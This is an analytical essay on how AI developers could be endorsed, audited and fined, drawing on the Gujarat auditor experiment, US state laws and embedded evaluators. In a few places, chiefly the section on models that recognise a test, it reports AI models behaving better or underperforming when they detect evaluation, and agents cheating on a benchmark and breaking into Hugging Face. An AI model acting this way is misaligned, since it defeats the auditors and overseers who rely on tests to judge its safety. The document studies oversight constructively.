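On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

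The signatures show that many people inside the companies are worried, or at least think it reasonable to prepare. They are much weaker evidence that these people would change jobs over it. Most of them risked little by signing, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, and OpenAI issued a statement supporting the aim, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories were also asking for something that no single employer can provide. A person who believes that no company can slow down alone may see little point in moving to a slightly more careful one.

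TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes another letter, in which nearly a thousand employees of the two companies took a bigger risk. They urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies had contracts to lose and were reportedly negotiating for one at the time.

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo left the same spring and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. The New York Times reported that June that he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, for refusing. OpenAI later dropped the condition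 and he kept the shares.

Kokotajlo's case is the closest thing we have to a measure of how much money a frontier researcher will give up on principle, and the amount is large. But he didn't move to a more careful developer, so an endorsement wouldn't have helped anyone hire him. Public resignations are also a skewed sample, because people who leave for a better offer rarely publish essays about it.

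Data on ordinary moves would be more useful, and the best-known figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Its 2025 *State of Talent Report* estimated that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, against 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire uses the database behind these numbers to find recruits for companies it invests in, so it has an interest in making the data look revealing. Anthropic had a reputation for being the more careful company, so the figures fit the idea that a name for safety helps in hiring. But Anthropic was also smaller, growing fast and handing out shares that were rising in value, any of which could produce the same pattern.

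### When an endorsement is informative

Suppose the body endorses companies that meet its standard, and the endorsement is worth 100 units to any company that has it. A careful company would spend 60 units to qualify, because it already does most of the tests. A careless company would spend 140, because it would have to start nearly from scratch. The careful company therefore applies and gains 40, while the careless one doesn't apply because it would lose 40. A recruit who sees the endorsement can conclude, without inspecting the company, that it is careful.

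The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for job applicants. A degree can impress employers even if the applicant learned nothing useful, provided that earning it is harder for less able people. Here the employer is trying to impress the applicants. An endorsement separates careful companies from careless ones only if it is worth more than a careful company spends to qualify and less than a careless company would have to spend.

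If the audit becomes lax, the careless company can pass for 90 by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff, so it gains 10 by applying. Both companies then qualify, and the recruit learns nothing from the endorsement.

The outcome depends on how well informed recruits are. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and recruits value an endorsement in proportion to the chance that its holder is careful. If every company has the endorsement, it is worth only 50, and careless companies that paid 90 for it have overpaid. Some of them then drop out, which raises the endorsement's value until it settles at 90, with one endorsed company in ten careless. Recruits could accept that error rate, but most won't know how easy the audit is to fool. As long as they treat the endorsement as worth 100, every careless company will get it, and half the endorsements will be wrong.

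The careless company would pay 140 to really meet the standard, or 90 to only appear to meet it. An endorsement that everyone holds isn't necessarily a failure. If the body could raise the endorsement's value to 150 and keep the audit strict, the careless company would pay the 140 and become careful, which is better than just identifying it as careless. With the lax audit, it would still cheat, because cheating is cheaper by 50. Adding rewards to an endorsement therefore makes honest auditors more important.

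### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a fairly good test of what happens when careless companies can qualify easily. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examines the programme's early years in the United States. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes of practice. But the association didn't require outside checks on whether they followed the codes and, as the title implies, didn't punish those that fell behind.

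King and Lenox compared companies' toxic chemical releases with what one would expect from plants of their size and type. They found no sign that the programme made members clean up faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

In the terms of the example, qualifying cost the careless company almost nothing. The badge was still worth having because it protected members' share prices. Investors apparently valued membership as a sign of safety, although it didn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Members may have differed from other companies in ways that King and Lenox couldn't fully allow for, and emissions are only one part of safety, but a hidden difference would have to be large to turn these results into a success. The association seems to have seen the problem, because in the 2000s it began requiring members to have outsiders certify their management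 systems.

An AI body would repeat the mistake if it endorsed every company that published a safety framework, since a careless developer can easily write one.

### Computing power, contracts, insurance and legal protection

If the endorsement's appeal to recruits doesn't make it valuable enough, others could attach further rewards to it. Karnofsky suggests priority access to computing power. That could be worth much more than cheaper hiring, because a developer short of chips loses time, and in the invented example each lost month costs about $167 million.

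It would also be hard to arrange. A supplier would have to make a paying customer wait, and would want something in return, such as a tax break or protection from blame. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing power, but they also build models or own stakes in companies that do, so a careful rival might doubt that they would apply the rule fairly. Developers with their own data centres could ignore it. The reward would also speed up the endorsed company, which is an odd reward for caution unless the company is so much safer than its rivals that the world gains from its lead.

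Governments could instead buy AI systems only from endorsed companies. They are large customers and can choose their suppliers without a new treaty. But companies win contracts by offering what the buyer wants. As TechRadar reported, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Whatever the merits of those limits, the company was penalised for setting them. An international body's endorsement won't be worth much to a company whose biggest government customer is looking for a supplier that sets fewer limits.

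Insurers have a better reason to care whether an endorsement is accurate, because they pay if it isn't. In the invented example, an insurer covering the company's $5 billion share of the $20 billion accident could charge $200 million less once tests had cut the risk by four percentage points. This is the same $200 million that the tests were already worth to the company, not an extra reward, but the directors would now see it in a yearly bill rather than as a remote possibility. However, an insurer would be unlikely to cover anything close to $5 billion for a risk with no history of claims. If it covered only $1 billion, the fair discount would be $40 million.

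Legal protection is another possible reward. Under an earlier version of California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, certification could have helped to shield developers from liability in civil lawsuits over their certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office called it a framework for independent assessments of safety risks. According to CIO Dive, it establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

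California now has a process that could produce endorsements, but a good assessment may not help a company in court. That depends on the wording Newsom signed, not on the earlier bill, which legislators had more than a year to change. If the signed wording gives no protection, a company could still show the assessment to a jury as evidence that it took care, but the jury could disregard it. The European Union's code of practice offers signatories a milder legal benefit, a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

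Protection from lawsuits would also be worth most to careless companies. Suppose a certificate halves the share of the damage that a company must pay for the same accident, from a quarter to an eighth. A company that has tested its model faces a 1% chance of the accident, so the certificate saves it $25 million on average. A company that hasn't tested faces a 5% chance, so the certificate would save it $125 million if it could get one anyway. It would then have less reason to run the tests, since it would bear less of the harm they prevent. Better recruits are a safer reward than legal protection, because a bad audit wouldn't reduce the compensation that accident victims receive.

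### Endorsing a company whose work is dangerous

All this assumes that sending good people to careful companies makes the world safer, and that is far from obvious. A body can find that a developer tests more thoroughly than its rivals and still think that nobody should build that kind of system. Recruits may take "meets the standard" to mean "safe", especially if they have just received an offer.

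The argument for endorsing such a company is Karnofsky's inaction risk. If someone will build the system anyway, it's better that the careful developer has the strongest staff. Karnofsky has partly acted on this argument himself. He now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He could still be right, but as an employee of a frontier developer he isn't a neutral judge of whether good people should work at one.

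A lot depends on where the recruits come from. If ten researchers leave a careless developer for an endorsed one, the number of researchers at the frontier stays the same, but more of them work under decent rules. If they come from universities instead, the frontier moves faster. What the recruits work on matters just as much. A recruit who strengthens the security of model weights makes the company safer, while one who makes training cheaper speeds up everyone who later copies the method. In the experiment by Hedblom and colleagues, people who felt they were working for a good cause worked faster, which is welcome in data entry but could be part of the problem at a company racing to build a dangerous system.

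When their most worried employees leave, the careless companies also lose the people most likely to object in a meeting or to use the confidential whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris. Leike's move gave Anthropic an experienced safety researcher and took one away from OpenAI. If an endorsement worked perfectly as a recruiting tool, all such employees would end up at the companies where they had least to report, and the body would lose its best sources at the companies it most needed to watch.

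The body could reduce the damage by limiting what it endorses and for how long. It might certify only a company's security, or its tests of one model, rather than the company as a whole. It could let each endorsement lapse when the company starts training a more capable model, so that nobody recruits in 2028 on the strength of a 2026 inspection. It could also state in the endorsement which dangers remain. All of these measures would make the endorsement worth less to companies than a simple seal of approval. If it became worth less than the 60 that a careful company pays to qualify, no one would apply, so the body can't be as candid as it likes unless it also has something else to offer.

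## How would audits work, and what makes them honest?

Most of what an international AI body could do depends on whether auditors can find out what happens inside a company and whether they report it truthfully. An endorsement is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and a fine usually requires evidence that the company would rather keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how such audits might work, drawing on industries that already use audits.

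### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer makes two promises in its published safety policy. It will test every new model for help with making pathogens before release, and it will let no more than 40 employees copy the model weights. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

The auditors first need a standard, and the company's own policy is the easiest one to use. Illinois, which requires audits by law, calls such a policy a frontier AI framework. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines it as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which leaves a lot to the company. The limit of 40 people is a good standard because an auditor can check it by counting, whereas a promise of "appropriate" access controls is so vague that a company could hardly break it.

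The auditors and the company then agree on which models, dangers and months the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so an audit of only the products on sale could easily have missed the problem.

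Auditors also need access to the model, the staff and the records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Interviews matter because a server log shows only the copies made in the normal way, and an engineer may know of another way. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

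For the weights, the auditors pick copies at random from the log and trace each one to a name on the list of 40. For pathogens, they rerun some of the company's tests and add their own, because a company that chooses all the tests can choose easy ones.

The auditors then write up a finding, which should include how sure they are. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Today's audits are therefore better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception.

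Before publication, the company can correct factual errors in the audit report. This is fair, since auditors can misread a log, but it also gives the company a chance to pressure them. METR handled this openly in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report, received another on 3 March, and published a review of each, explaining how the two reviews differed. The company also needs time to fix real faults. If 55 people can copy the weights, it can remove access for 15 of them in a day, but a better pathogen test might take months.

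The last step is the consequence, which could be a public report, a lost endorsement, or a referral to a regulator that can impose a fine. A good result also has to expire because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies keep changing their models, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Following a policy and having a good one

Checking whether only 40 people can copy the weights takes patience but no new science. It's much harder to judge whether 40 is few enough, or whether the pathogen test would catch a dangerous model. The company might ask its model all 200 test questions, record the answers honestly, and still release something that helps a poisoner, because the questions were the wrong ones. To judge the test, auditors would need to know how scores relate to what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and there is little data on that.

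METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is an example of an adequacy check. Anthropic had assessed the risks from AI systems that automate AI research, partly by surveying how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, question wording and framing, and had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That conclusion could still be right, and Anthropic may have followed its own policy perfectly, in which case an auditor who only checked compliance with the policy would have had nothing to report.

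Other experts might have judged the survey differently, because there are few agreed methods for this work. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute criticised the tests researchers use to check whether a model secretly works against its developers. Many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions, as Transformer reported in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* The Cambridge researcher José Hernández-Orallo told Transformer that the science of evaluation was "non-existent". He later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he presumably still sees some value in audits.

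This affects what a body can punish. If an audit finds that 55 people could copy the weights, the company can hardly dispute it. But if the auditors think the company's pathogen test is too weak, the company can hire experts who disagree, and a court would have no accepted method for choosing between them. The body could partly solve this problem by publishing minimum requirements, such as a list of tasks that every pathogen test must include. Auditors would then only have to check that the tasks were included. But someone would still have to choose the right tasks, and a mistake in the list would affect every company's test.

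### The Gujarat experiment

Even a simple measurement is useless if the auditor gains by misreporting it. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, a court order required highly polluting factories in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the wastewater and the chimney, and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the measurements at a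 typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

The researchers took all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit, whatever the report said.
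- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories stayed under the old rules. Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of them, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

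Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust and soot from their chimneys, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors passed about 85% of readings and the back-checks only 56%, so about 29% of the readings were false passes.

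The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported fewer passes under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the dust readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories.) The improvement was mostly in water pollution, which fell by 0.3 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 60 milligrams per litre. This is twice the legal limit, and a drop that large was possible because the dirtiest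 factories were so far above the limit. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping their readings shrinks the difference to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers argue that those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be chance.

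So the worst polluters cut their pollution most, though few cut it enough to meet the legal limit. This makes sense, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Honest audits seem to have changed the factories' conduct mainly where an honest report would expose them to severe penalties.

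Because the researchers changed four things at once, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no group got the other changes without it. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors. About 30% of factories in both groups submitted no audit, although the regulator could close them for that. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including cleanup, and brought benefits of about $7,300.

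### What this implies for AI auditors

An AI developer that hires its own auditor is in the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old rules. The auditor wants next year's contract, and the easiest way to get it is to report that the developer narrowly meets the standard. Gujarat also had rules against false reports, so such rules won't help much unless someone checks the reports.

An international AI body could copy the new rules fairly closely. It could charge every developer a fee, assign the auditors, pay them a fixed amount and have a second team repeat a fifth of their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest part of this. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they want researchers to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of their contributors work for organisations that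 already evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so these contributors have an interest in more audits, though no obvious interest in having the auditors checked.

Back-checks would be easier in AI than in Gujarat in one respect: a factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can repeat a test almost exactly. Back-checks would be less useful for judging whether a policy is adequate, because two honest teams might disagree. If a body paid auditors for agreeing with the back-checkers on such questions, the auditors would mostly learn to guess what the back-checkers thought.

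The bigger difficulty is finding enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer. Choosing at random among three nonprofits doesn't achieve much, particularly if one has already worked with the developer and another lacks the staff. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. When audits require this kind of learning, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

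METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. It still depends on those companies, because one that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back. However, five months after METR criticised Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. That's encouraging, but Anthropic was competing to look open at the time, and a company with more to hide might not have done the same.

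### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, it is mainly the states that have turned safety policies and audits into legal duties. Their laws differ in what a company can be fined for:

| Law | A bad audit result | Refusing an audit | Lying about risks | Breaking its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | no audit required | no audit required | fine | fine |
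| New York RAISE Act, as amended | no audit required | no audit required | probably a fine | probably a fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | probably no fine for the result alone | fine, from 2028 | probably a fine | probably a fine |

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company fails to publish these documents, conceals an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law doesn't require an audit, so the attorney general would often need a whistleblower or a leak to discover that a company had broken its framework.

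New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it probably punishes the same conduct. In both states, a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which had passed the state's House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Cooley describes the change as a move from transparency to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send copies to the attorney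 general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026).

A developer that refuses the audit breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a fine. Failing the audit probably carries no penalty of its own, since the official summary on LegiScan lists penalties for violating the act but mentions none for a bad result. If the auditor finds that 55 people could copy the weights, the attorney general could use the report as evidence that the company had broken its framework, which is probably a violation in itself, as in California. The attorney general's office would then have to decide whether to seek a fine for that violation.

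The audit might also miss a lot of ordinary harm. *SB0315*, which the Illinois Senate passed, defined catastrophic risk as the danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Under that definition, a developer could satisfy its auditor even if its chatbot harmed people one at a time.

From Gujarat's perspective, the weakest part of the law is that the developer hires its own auditor. Legislators amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also made large developers pay fees towards administering the law. The state could use a similar fee to pay the auditors itself, though the legislature would probably have to authorise it.

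California's AB 1405, which created the register of AI auditors mentioned earlier, regulates the auditors instead. A March 2026 version of the bill prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosures and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Any penalty would therefore fall mainly on an auditor who lied or had a conflict of interest. A developer that failed or refused an audit would not break this law, because AB 1405 only sets rules for audits that other laws require. California does not require safety audits of frontier developers, whereas Illinois does but lets developers choose their auditors.

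### Embedded evaluators

A yearly audit gives outsiders only an occasional look at a company, while the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are supposed to work inside the companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

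The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about who would control what the evaluators published. Unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position had softened by the 8th. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

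On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has fewer rights and needs approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

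Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is more worrying. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose its partnership with Anthropic by writing an honest report, whereas an auditor in Gujarat under the old rules risked losing one small contract.

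OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they cover specific technical questions:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
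- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These investigations are useful, but thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy, and argues that the access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but an employee is often the only person who knows that colleagues skipped a test.

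OpenAI's dismissal of three employees around the start of October may also make others more reluctant to answer evaluators' questions, whatever the reason for it. The company said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

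Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily and could presumably end them. Nobody yet knows how either would react to a finding that threatened an important release. Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may also start to adopt the company's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, though their own experiment shows that better incentives can do a lot to counteract this. An international body could rotate the evaluators and pay them itself.

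### Models that recognise a test

In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. An AI model may do something similar without anyone at the company planning it. If it picks up signs that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or score below its true ability on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". METR's disagreements with Anthropic's sabotage report in early 2026 included concern about it, according to an AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

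If auditors run 3,000 tests that resemble ordinary use and the model never misbehaves, they can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 times. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and is careful in those, only the other 300 are useful evidence, so the auditors can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 100. If it recognises all of them, the auditors learn almost nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and running more of the same tests won't help.

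Auditors can make tests more realistic, but they can't easily tell how many the model still recognises as tests. They can also look at evidence that doesn't come from tests. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes checking whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during real use inside the company, and Goodfire's involves examining what happens inside the model. Records of real use can also miss problems, because a model may not yet have encountered the situation in which it would misbehave.

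An honest auditor would have to report this uncertainty, which makes it hard to fine a company over how its model might behave. Evaluation awareness interferes much less with auditing what the company's staff did. However a model behaves in tests, an auditor can still check the server log to see whether 55 people could copy its weights.

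## How large must a penalty be, and when does it backfire?

An audit that catches a company breaking the rules won't change its conduct if the company can pay the fine and still come out ahead. The economist Gary Becker set out the arithmetic in *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 paper that treated offenders as people who weigh what an offence brings in against what it is likely to cost them. For a company that looks only at its average profit, a penalty deters a violation if

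p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company ends up paying, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the violation. A one in ten chance of a $100 million fine therefore deters only violations worth less than $10 million.

### A fine worth 11 days of turnover

In a hypothetical example, a company has a yearly turnover of $50 billion and earns an extra $50 million in profit for each day it releases a model earlier. It is much bigger than the company with three months of tests to run. If the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as European Union law generally does for developers of general-purpose models, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. That is about 11 days of turnover, or the extra profit from releasing 30 days early.

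| Length of the skipped test | Gain from skipping it | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $500 million | more than one in three |
| 30 days | $1.5 billion | certainty, and the company only breaks even |
| 60 days | $3 billion | no chance is high enough |

The chance of paying is usually lower than the chance of getting caught. If auditors discover half of all skipped tests, and the regulator wins a fine in half of those cases, p is a quarter. The maximum fine then deters the company only from skipping tests that take less than seven and a half days. Regulators also tend to reserve the maximum for the worst cases, and they can take years to impose a fine. To a company that could earn 10% a year on its money, a $1.5 billion fine due in four years costs only about $1 billion today.

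The company has other reasons to comply. It would bear part of the damage from an accident, it might lose customers, and its directors may fear a huge fine more than its expected cost justifies. These reasons could easily persuade it to run a 10-day test, but for a 60-day test they would have to be worth another $1.5 billion, even if the maximum fine were certain.

Becker pointed out that inspectors cost money while a higher fine costs almost nothing, so it can be cheaper to raise the fine (F) than the chance of catching a violation (p). But regulators make mistakes. Suppose the fine were $15 billion and a careful company had a 2% chance of paying it wrongly, because experts disagreed about whether its pathogen test was good enough. Its expected loss would be $300 million, and it might sensibly stop admitting evaluators. Very large fines are safer for violations that anyone can count, like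 letting 55 people copy the model weights when the policy allows 40.

A cap creates a different problem, which another economist, George Stigler, described in 1970. If a small offence brings the maximum penalty, no further penalty discourages the offender from committing a large one. A company that has skipped a 60-day test and expects to pay the full $1.5 billion would face no additional fine for lying to the auditors. The fine for skipping a test should therefore be well below the fine for hiding that it was skipped.

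### Daily fines in American bills

Several American bills would penalize a company for each day of a violation, which avoids a fixed cap. One of them is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

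The penalty would be up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. This figure may be unreliable, because it comes from a small news site and the same article elsewhere leaves out "per violation". If it's right, it is far too low for a company like the one in the example, which would gain $2.25 billion by ignoring the 45 days altogether. The maximum fine for one violation on each of those days would total $11.25 million, or 0.5% of the gain. The board would have to find 200 separate violations a day to cancel the gain.

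The fine could keep growing after the release, if the law treats every day that an untested model stays on sale as another day of violation. Other proposals set higher rates:

- A draft of the Great American AI Act, by two members of the House of Representatives, has penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. They would also apply to a developer that didn't comply with its audit duties or made material misrepresentations, according to Roll Call.
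- New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, as reported in PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.
- A bill on access for the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a minimum of $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

For the example company, this is how long one violation would have to last before the fines cancelled the $500 million gain from skipping a 10-day test:

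| Proposal | Fine per day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| NSA access bill | $100,000 (the minimum) | 5,000 |
| Warner's bill | $250,000 | 2,000 |
| Great American AI Act, draft | $1 million | 500 |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | $1 million | 500 |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | $3 million | 167 |

AI companies replace their models often, so some of these fines would stop growing long before they were large enough to matter. As drafted, the NSA bill would also require the attorney general to warn a company and give it seven days to comply before starting enforcement. A company could release its model, wait for the warning, comply on the seventh day and pay nothing. In the example, those seven days alone are worth $350 million.

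Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* said an earlier bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies. That seems too optimistic if being early is worth around $50 million a day. For a smaller developer that gains $100,000 a day, even Warner's figure would outweigh that gain if the chance of paying was above 40%. Unlike a fixed daily amount, a fine tied to turnover adjusts to the size of the company.

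Warner's bill has not become law. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call reported that Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Democrats take over the Senate majority in January and say they will make AI a priority, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so they would have to reintroduce this one, and President Trump could veto it.

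A weak fine might be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of them began charging parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently felt less bad about keeping the teachers waiting once they could pay for it. AI companies differ from parents, but directors who would hesitate to break a safety law may find it easier to approve a budget line for "regulatory costs".

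### Why a fine can't price a catastrophe

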